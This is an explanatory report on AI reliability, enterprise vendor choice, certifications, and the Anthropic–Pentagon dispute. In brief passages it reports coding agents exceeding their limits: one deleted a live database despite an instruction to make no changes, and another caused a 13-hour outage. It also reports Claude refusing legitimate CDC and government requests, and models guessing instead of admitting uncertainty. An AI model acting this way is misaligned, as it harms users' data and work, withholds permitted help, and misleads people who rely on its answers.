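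An agent that can find and fix its own mistakes is much more reliable than one that can't. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them, it does as well as an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps. Such repairs are often possible in software, where tests quickly expose many faults. They are harder in a legal memo, where a false statement in the second paragraph can affect everything after it.

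The research organization METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. In METR's first study, published in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%.

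Compounding alone would produce a gap of about that size. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task and has a one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, its horizon is 19 minutes at 80% and 52 seconds at 99%. Newer models have far longer horizons, but by the same calculation, a model with a 24-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of only 21 minutes at 99%.

A 50% success rate can be valuable when failures are easy to notice and do little harm. A programmer whose agent fails half the time can discard the code that doesn't pass its tests and try again. An insurer can't take back letters it has already sent, so it needs more consistent results. Some tests require this consistency. In one data-analysis test run by Artificial Analysis, a model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in all five attempts. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would get credit for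 a task 59% of the time.

### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can either say so or guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests have encouraged guessing because they reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the firm's own test, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, and models must answer them without search or other tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

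$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get right. This rate is not the share of all its answers that were false. For October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max" effort, which lets them reason longest before answering, and the two Google models ran at "high".

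Opus guesses more often than the Google models, but it also gets more questions right. The firm publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which can be used to work out how each model did on a typical 100 questions.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
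| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The best model depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and an incomplete or missing one is worth nothing. Opus is best if a wrong answer costs less than about 60 cents, as it might for someone collecting ideas to check later. Carbon is best from there up to about $4. Above that, Argon is best, so a hospital pharmacist might well prefer it even though it leaves half the questions unanswered.

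A model that marks the drafts it is unsure about also makes checking cheaper. Suppose the insurer's model makes mistakes in 2% of drafts. It marks a tenth of all drafts as doubtful, and those contain four-fifths of the mistakes. If the insurer checks only the marked drafts, it earns $31.80 per draft, compared with $26 if it checks everything and $20 if it checks nothing. The benefit comes from calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Marking drafts at random would save the insurer little.

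A business cannot infer its own error rate from these test results, because the questions are deliberately hard and most business systems let the model consult the company's documents. Vendors' own figures are even harder to compare. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it reported for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within hours of posting it. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the figures reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model, using a different definition and different questions.

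### Why models that guess still rank highly

Models that often guess do well in overall rankings. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' combined score for about nine tests, despite a hallucination rate of 86% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in November with a rate of 59%. One explanation is that customers care little about calibration.

The index is weak evidence for that, because its weights are a matter of judgment. Coding, office work and science together count for 75% of the total, factual accuracy for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4% and nothing else changed, it would gain less than three points out of 100.

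Guessing lowers a model's score on the index. For example, a model that correctly answers 60 of 100 questions and declines the rest would earn 6 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations. If it guessed at the other 40 and got four right, it would earn 6.4 points for accuracy but none for avoiding hallucinations. The leading models therefore rank highly because they are strong at other tasks, despite their guessing.

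A cautious model can also lead. Carbon took first place on October 28 with the second-lowest hallucination rate of any model tested. Argon's position depended on which tests the index included. In September it tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points, partly because of its low hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A month later the firm introduced a new version of the index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57 points and Argon 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

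Prices also don't show whether customers will pay more for calibration. At standard rates, Carbon cost $7.76 per test task, GPT-6 Astra $6.25 and Opus 5.5 $10.04, so the price did not rise as guessing fell. But Google was offering Carbon to selected users at half price, perhaps more to win customers than because of what they would pay for calibration.

Users can also dislike a model that ranks highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. His main complaint is that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. For a business, this is also a kind of error, because an answer can be correct without addressing what the user meant to ask.

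### What errors have cost companies

Companies report losing time both to checking AI output and to mistakes they didn't catch. In 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers surveyed 1,150 US office workers, and 40% said they had received polished but useless AI-generated work in the past month. Each case took nearly two hours to deal with. In January 2026 the software company Workday estimated that correcting and redoing AI output used up nearly 40% of the time AI saved. These figures rely on workers' own estimates, and both companies sell products for managing staff.

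Losses from uncaught mistakes are harder to isolate. EY surveyed 975 executives at large companies in 2025, and 64% said AI-related risks had cost their company more than $1 million. Those losses include ones from regulatory breaches and biased results, so the figure is a poor measure of losses from hallucinations alone. In a McKinsey survey the same year, nearly a third of respondents said inaccurate AI output had caused problems at their organization.

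Errors in a report prepared with the help of AI cost Deloitte Australia part of its fee. The Australian government paid the firm A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found about 20 errors, including references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that its team had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations still stood.

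Checking whether each source existed would have taken a few hours. Deloitte and its client both missed the errors before publication, but one expert reader found them. The refund was only part of the loss, since newspapers around the world covered the story and Deloitte's business depends on its reputation for careful work. Deloitte, which deployed the model, bore that loss rather than OpenAI, which provided it. Courts have made other deployers pay for false output, as a later section covers.

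An agent that can act may do more damage than one that only writes. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted an investor's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. He recovered the data, and Replit then separated customers' test databases from their live ones. This reduced *L*, the loss when the agent makes a mistake, without making the agent more accurate. Reducing *L* is often cheaper than reducing *e*.

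Some companies have scaled back their use of AI. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again while keeping the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 planned job cuts in August 2025, weeks after saying a voice bot was reducing calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing.

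An S&P Global survey in 2025 found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Respondents mainly blamed cost, data privacy and security. Errors add to the cost because AI output has to be checked, but the survey does not show how much they add. Models have improved greatly since then, so some projects that failed in 2025 might work now.

### When the service fails

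A model that gives excellent answers can still be unreliable, because customers also depend on the servers and networks that deliver it. In June 2025 ChatGPT was partly unavailable for much of a day after a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. In November a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, blocked access to both ChatGPT and Claude.

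A service that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year, and one that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 9. Users notice an outage immediately, so it seldom causes the hidden losses that wrong answers cause. An outage costs more if the company no longer has staff who can do the work by hand.

Using a second provider can reduce downtime. If two services are each down 0.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year. But failures are not always independent, and in the Cloudflare fault two competing providers failed together because they relied on the same network.

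Faults in the service can also make answers worse without causing an outage. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's systems lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Anthropic had not changed the model, and its regular tests did not reveal the problem users were complaining about. A customer that had measured a low error rate in July and stopped checking might not have noticed the problem either.

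AI agents can cause outages too. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent had deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service in December 2025, interrupting the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions, not the AI. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage even if the agent had made the same decision.

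## How companies choose an AI vendor

Large companies say that accuracy and security matter more to them than price when they choose an AI vendor. But judging from their purchases, they usually consider only vendors that satisfy their security and legal staff, then choose among those on capability, convenience and price.

### From shortlist to monitoring

A bank that wants a model to help its staff draft letters about loans will probably start its shortlist with its existing suppliers. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. When an established supplier offered a suitable product, 65% preferred it, citing trust, easy integration and simpler procurement. A new lab can get around this preference by selling through the bank's existing cloud provider.

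The bank's security staff then send each vendor a questionnaire about who stores the prompts, who holds the encryption keys, and when the vendor's employees may read what the bank's staff typed. They also ask for certificates, which the next section covers. The weakness of this step is that vendors describe themselves. Some US local governments have AI vendors fill in a standard form called a FactSheet, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports that some vendors struggled to answer parts of it.

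Lawyers review the terms next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a clause that forbids the provider from training its models on the customer's data and lets the customer audit compliance. The customer should also approve any other firms that will handle its data, and the provider should report a breach soon enough for the customer to meet its own legal deadline, which is 72 hours in the EU. Legal review can rule out even the strongest model. In June 2026, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had started keeping users' data longer, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026).

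The bank then tries the remaining models on its own letters. Novo Nordisk, a drug company, tested many models on the paperwork for clinical trials. Kahn reports that the company's Claude-based system cut the time to compile a trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Company tests like these seldom expose rare failures.

The contract makes the vendor's answers binding, and the bank then has to check that they are still true. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises customers to update their file on a provider whenever the model version changes. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in November, so a customer following this advice would have updated its file twice in five months.

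Few buyers seem to check a lab's policy on catastrophic risk. The file just described should record the provider's status under the EU's AI Act, its published summary of training data and its certificates. That list doesn't include the provider's plans for preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic does promote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable, in its sales sheet *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*. The sheet quotes an executive at nCino, a banking software company, who said that one of its first questions to providers was about their "trust and security policy." A provider could answer that question by describing its catastrophic-risk policy or its encryption.

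Many purchases skip most of these steps. Tully, Redfern and colleagues estimate in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that 27% of companies' spending on AI applications begins with individual employees who adopt a tool themselves, compared with 7% for traditional software. Including tools that employees buy with their own credit cards would bring the figure close to 40%. By the time security staff send the vendor a questionnaire, hundreds of employees may already depend on the product.

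### What buyers say

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 US managers and executives in July 2026 for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of those 500, 78% called accurate, high-quality output very important when deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Security and data handling came next at 75%, then legal and compliance requirements at 73%. Only 52% called total cost very important, which placed it eighth of 12 factors. The margin of error is 4 percentage points, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but cost is clearly lower.

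Respondents whose companies had changed their AI setup in the past year gave similar answers. At the largest companies, 49% named better quality as a major reason, 48% named security or data governance, and 22% named lower cost. At companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, the figures were 65%, 65% and 28%.

These answers have two weaknesses as evidence that safety wins customers. First, respondents can call every factor very important, because they don't have to choose between them. Second, most of the changes were additions. Among the largest companies, 44% had added a platform and only 5% had reduced the number they used, so few can have dropped one vendor for a safer one.

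### Why the figures for Claude differ

If safety sells, Anthropic should be doing well with large companies, but estimates of its success vary widely. Two of the best-known come from firms that disclose their investments in the labs. Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put Anthropic first, with 40% of companies' spending on access to models. Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. The Decoder reports that the executives Andreessen Horowitz surveyed expected Anthropic's share to be 18% in 2026.

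The two surveys also measured different markets. Menlo weighted each answer by the size of the company's AI use and included startups that build applications on models. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large companies and left out AI coding startups, which are among the heaviest users of Claude. Figures the labs gave investors in summer 2025 support Menlo's ranking but suggest a smaller gap. Kahn reports that Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from its API and OpenAI $2.9 billion.

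Other surveys count customers instead of money. SaaStr cites one by Enterprise Technology Research, a market research firm. Ramp, which provides company credit cards and bill payment, counts how many of its business customers pay each lab. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives Ramp's results for October.

| Source | Who | What counted | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
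| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Models in production | 44% | 78% |
| SaaStr, March 2026 | About 500 respondents | In use, with plans to continue | 48% | 56% |
| Morning Consult, July 2026 | 500 managers at companies with 5,000 or more staff | Claude or ChatGPT Enterprise approved or in use | 20% | 44% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | US businesses that use Ramp | Any payment that month | 44.8% | 40.6% |

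Morning Consult's 20% for Claude is the lowest figure, and its choice of respondents probably explains much of the gap. The managers it surveyed could come from any department and may not know what their company's programmers use. Some may also use Claude without realising it. Microsoft switched parts of its Copilot assistant to Claude because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better, but a manager at a company that uses Copilot would naturally answer "Copilot". Among the largest companies, 73% had approved or used Copilot.

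Ramp's figure has the opposite bias. It counts a company as an AI vendor's customer even if only one employee has a subscription, and the businesses that use Ramp are unusually keen on AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 55.9% of them paid for AI in September, while a representative government survey in the spring found that 19.8% of US businesses had used it in the previous two weeks.

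Customer counts are also a poor measure of revenue, because 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data provide 80% of the combined revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from those businesses. If that 1% bought only from Anthropic and the rest bought only from OpenAI, OpenAI would have 99% of the customers but 20% of the revenue.

The sources that track change over time all show Anthropic gaining customers or customer spending in 2025 and 2026, but none shows how much of that gain came from safety.

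### What buyers do

Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed preferences, which people show by what they choose, and the two can differ a good deal. In Menlo's 2024 survey, companies that moved to a new model most often gave security and safety as a reason (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%) (quoted in Willison, 2024). Yet Menlo also noted in that survey that some companies had switched to Claude when its new model became the best available. By mid-2025, Menlo had concluded from a survey of 150 technical leaders that performance "dictates vendor choice" (BigDATAwire, 2025).

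Usage data also suggest that customers choose models for their performance. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied three model releases using data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Demand for the improved models rose and then levelled off within a few weeks. OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers and people chatting with fictional characters, so a bank would probably adopt a new model more slowly. But programmers are also the main customers. In Ramp's October data, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

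Price matters more than the surveys suggest. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Fable 5, then the most capable model on the market, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month. It cost about twice as much as OpenAI's best model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* adds that some companies had made cheaper models the default for all staff. These models often came from the same labs, so companies could save money without changing vendors. That may explain why so few managers in the Morning Consult survey named cost as a reason for changing platforms.

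Buyers will still pay for quality in important work. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, found that overall demand responds little to price, and that businesses pay high prices for critical tasks while hobbyists look for cheap models. IBM built a coding tool with Claude and other models. IBM's chief commercial officer told Kahn that the tool would not be good enough without Claude, but would probably be too expensive if it used only Claude.

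Safety has a larger role in customers' own accounts. The Salesforce clients pressed for Claude because they thought it was more secure. This is better evidence than a survey rating because they acted on a specific reason. Kahn adds that independent safety tests supported their view. But the account of their motives comes from a Salesforce executive, and Claude was also the best at coding. Amazon had also built Claude into its cloud service, the world's largest, so many companies could use it without moving their data or approving a new supplier.

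Anthropic's sales sheet has similar testimony. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, said that Claude stood out in its tests for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors" and for writing accurate code. The nCino executive described asking about trust first and then being amazed by the model's performance. Both accounts suggest that buyers wanted safety and performance together, though a vendor picks the most flattering accounts for its sales material.

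Many buyers may treat safety as a minimum requirement, which would explain both their survey answers and their purchases. Suppose a bank rejects any model if more than 2% of test attacks on it succeed. A vendor that cuts its rate from 3% to 1.5% can compete for the contract, but cutting it further to 0.5% doesn't improve its chances, because the bank chooses among the acceptable models by quality and price. The bank's managers can truthfully call security very important even though they chose between the finalists on other grounds.

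### When data protection and misuse monitoring conflicted

A 2026 dispute shows how buyers respond when two kinds of safety conflict. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so checking each request and deleting it immediately is not enough. Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept nothing, and the new rule ended that option for its strongest models.

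Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that customers generally understood the purpose of its data log requirement, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models on these terms. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. OpenAI saw a chance to compete for these customers. In August it previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse without giving OpenAI access to the prompts, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

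Anthropic announced its own solution on September 1, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributes to customers' complaints. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still checks for misuse, but it sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. More than 100 customers helped design the solution, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

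These buyers' concern about data protection led Anthropic to redesign its product. They did not object to monitoring for dangerous misuse, but they would not give up their confidentiality for it. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. It still screens these customers' requests as they arrive, but without the longer-term monitoring it had introduced to catch more sophisticated misuse.

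Ramp attributes Fable 5's slow start to its price, but some companies may have avoided it because of the retention rule. Price probably mattered more in Ramp's sample, which leans towards technology companies.

### How to separate safety from capability

Anthropic could use its own sales records to estimate what data protection is worth. The new safeguards do not change the model's behavior or price, so the company could compare customers that received zero retention in September with those that did not. If Fable's share of spending rose from 5% to 15% in the first group and from 10% to 14% in the second, the second group's 4-point rise would reflect other causes, such as the release of Fable 5.1 a day before the announcement. The remaining 6 points of the first group's 10-point rise would be the effect of zero retention, if the new model appealed equally to both groups.

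Catastrophic-risk policies rarely change in such a convenient way, so researchers would need to run an experiment. In a choice experiment, or conjoint analysis, people choose repeatedly between products whose features the researcher varies at random. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes how researchers use the method to estimate what people will pay for a feature, including in studies of privacy and trust.

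For AI vendors, several hundred real buyers could each choose between a dozen pairs of imaginary vendors. The vendors would differ in accuracy, resistance to attacks, data retention, availability through the buyer's cloud, catastrophic-risk policy and price. Because the features vary independently, the safest vendor would not also tend to be the most capable, as it may be in the real market. The researchers would give each vendor a score *U*, a weighted sum of its features, and choose the weights that best predict the buyers' choices using

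$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}}$$

Suppose that halving the number of successful attacks adds 0.5 to a vendor's score, and each extra $1,000 a year in price subtracts 0.02. Buyers would then choose the more secure of two otherwise equal vendors 62% of the time, and they would value the extra security at 0.5 / 0.02 × $1,000 = $25,000 a year. An independently audited catastrophic-risk policy that added only 0.04 would be worth $2,000 a year.

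Testing several levels of security would show whether buyers stop paying more once a vendor is safe enough. Respondents would still be spending imaginary money, and they might answer in ways that make them look responsible. Researchers could reduce these problems by recruiting buyers who are about to sign a contract and comparing their answers with the vendor they actually choose. They should also study security staff, lawyers and the managers who will use the model separately, since lawyers may approve or reject a purchase because of a feature that matters little to the managers.

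## What regulated industries and governments require of AI vendors

Hospitals, banks and government agencies often cannot buy from an AI vendor that lacks the required evidence, such as certificates or test reports, however good its model is. This evidence, called assurance, lets buyers rely on the vendor's claims. The most common certificates cover how the vendor runs its business, and only some rules require anyone to test what the model does.

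### Certificates about the vendor

To get a SOC 2 report, a vendor describes its controls, such as who can open customers' files and how it responds to a security breach, and gives an accounting firm records showing that the controls exist. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. Large buyers usually want a Type 2 report, which covers whether the controls worked over several months. The accountants do not test the model's answers, so a vendor whose chatbot invents court cases could still get a clean report.

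ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard specifically for AI published in December 2023, requires a vendor to have an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, and written assessments of how its systems could affect people. An outside body audits all of this, issues a three-year certificate, and checks again every year. The standard sets no maximum error rate and does not require a model to pass any particular test.

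Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a US hospital that shares patients' records with an AI vendor needs a contract called a business associate agreement. In it, the vendor promises to protect the records, report breaches and hold its own suppliers to the same terms. The vendor must also analyze its security risks. The government issues no HIPAA certificate, so hospitals often ask for a SOC 2 report or similar evidence. HIPAA does not set standards for how accurately a model interprets the records.

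FedRAMP, the US government's program for cloud services, requires a vendor to document its security controls, about 400 of them at the "High" level. An independent assessor checks them and tries to break into the service. The vendor must then report on its security for as long as agencies use the service. In 2025 the program began testing a faster route that relies more on automated checks. Like the other three, FedRAMP provides little evidence of whether the model's answers are correct.

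### Rules that test the model

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to testing AI products the way it would test a drug. Software that diagnoses a disease can count as a medical device, and its maker must state its purpose and show how well it works, for example on scans whose diagnosis is already known. Most devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Because AI models change often, the maker can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. Updates that follow the plan then need no new application. These requirements usually apply to the company that builds the diagnostic tool, not to the provider of the general model inside it.

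US banks test the models they use, including those they buy. Guidance that regulators issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, established the practice. A bank's validators examine the reasoning behind a model, compare its predictions with what happened and monitor it in use. The guidance calls for vendors to supply test results and explain their product's limits. If a vendor keeps its methods secret, the bank has to rely more on its own tests. The regulators had numerical models in mind, such as those that estimate a borrower's chance of default. A bank can check those estimates against actual defaults, but a letter drafted by a language model has no single right answer to compare it with. In the EU, banks need contracts that let them inspect suppliers of important technology services and end the relationship in an orderly way.

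The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Vendors of systems for these uses will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Most will assess their own compliance, but an outside body will examine certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A vendor that prepared for the original date has therefore paid for compliance at least 16 months before the law excludes rivals that have not complied.

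The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They address catastrophic risk more directly than most other rules do, requiring providers of the most capable models to test for risks of large-scale harm, including by attacking the models as an adversary would, and to reduce those risks.

US federal agencies have their own rules for buying AI. Two White House budget office memos from April 2025 require agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those used in decisions about benefits, before deploying them, and forbid vendors to train commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A third memo, from December 2025, covers language models. Contracts must address whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, and the vendor normally supplies its usage policy, a summary of how it trained and evaluated the model, and a way for users to report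 bad answers.

The table gives rough costs where they are known. The EU figures come from a 2021 study for the European Commission and apply to a company that has no quality management system yet.

| Requirement | Cost to the vendor | Does anyone test the model's behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Usually tens of thousands of dollars per audit | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Usually tens of thousands of dollars, plus yearly audits | No |
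| HIPAA agreement | No official fee, but legal and security work | No |
| FedRAMP | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars | No, only the service's security |
| FDA 510(k) | $26,067 standard fee in fiscal 2026, plus studies | Yes, for the stated use |
| Bank validation | The bank pays for most of the testing | Yes, in the bank's own use |
| EU high-risk duties | €193,000–330,000 to set up, then about €71,000 a year | Yes, usually by the vendor |
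| US federal AI rules | Not known | Yes, by the agency, for high-impact uses |

### When every competitor has the certificate

The first vendor to get a certificate profits the most from it. Suppose that government agencies spend $100 million a year on AI services and buy only from certified vendors. Vendors make a 20% profit on these sales before paying $3 million a year for the certificate. The only certified vendor would earn $17 million a year. If five certified vendors split the sales equally, each would sell $20 million and earn $1 million.

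None of the five vendors can use the certificate to win customers from the others, but none can give it up, because a vendor without it could no longer sell to the agencies. The break-even condition therefore counts the sales a vendor would lose without the certificate, rather than sales gained from competitors. A smaller vendor that could expect sales of $10 million would make $2 million before paying for the certificate, too little to cover the cost, so it would stay out. The five keep an advantage over companies too small to afford the certificate, even if those companies are just as careful.

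AI vendors quickly matched one another's ISO/IEC 42001 certification, with Amazon, Google and Anthropic all announcing certificates for AI products between November 2024 and January 2025. Insurers (covered in a later section) can also ask for such standards.

### What the Pentagon demanded

A vendor can have every certificate a buyer asks for and still lose the business over its terms of use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the security approvals Anthropic had obtained before its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, Claude received FedRAMP High authorization. A month later, the department signed a two-year agreement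 with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon also tested how a new Claude model behaved before approving it. Its staff and outside cloud companies gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared the answers with people's and with a baseline. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests.

Military users had a version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed much that the commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, enforce the limits, or switch off a model that the military was already using.

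In fall 2025, while discussing a new military platform with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

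In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs for national defense. Anthropic refused on February 26.

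The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Hours after the talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI seemed to accept the contract terms Anthropic had rejected, but said other contractual and technical safeguards would rule out the uses Anthropic opposed. Many critics doubted this, and OpenAI later said the announcement had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and that it was renegotiating some terms. If OpenAI was right about its safeguards, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than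 to a supplier writing them into the contract.

### The government's reasons

The Pentagon's basic position was that the president and the military, who answer to voters and the law, should decide which lawful operations to carry out, without a supplier's veto. This argument does not depend on whether the supplier's limits are wise, because a company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid something else, and voters cannot remove its managers.

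The department also worried that Claude might fail when troops needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised concern that the company might disable its software. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how the military had used Claude.

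Michael also said that in December Anthropic had expected the military to call the company for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. A commander under attack might not have time to call.

The Pentagon also could not avoid depending on Anthropic's judgment by keeping the model it had already tested, because it would eventually need a newer one, and Anthropic decides how to train each new version. Claude's training had already interfered with government work at least once. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped resolve the problem.

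These are good reasons for a military to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract. The lawsuits concerned whether the government could also declare the company a security risk and tell others not to deal with it.

### Two courts, two laws

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the first designation, which rested on a 2010 law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also ruled against Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor.

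Much of her reasoning relied on the government's conduct. The written case against Anthropic was a four-page memo. The government had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference left was that the government did not trust Anthropic. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

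The second designation rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. As Bot Mutiny recounts, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. They concluded that it covered Anthropic because the company shapes Claude's behavior through training. The law, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

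The majority took the practical danger seriously. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the opinion also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

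Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Both descriptions fit every lab's models. If they were sufficient grounds for exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company it no longer trusted.

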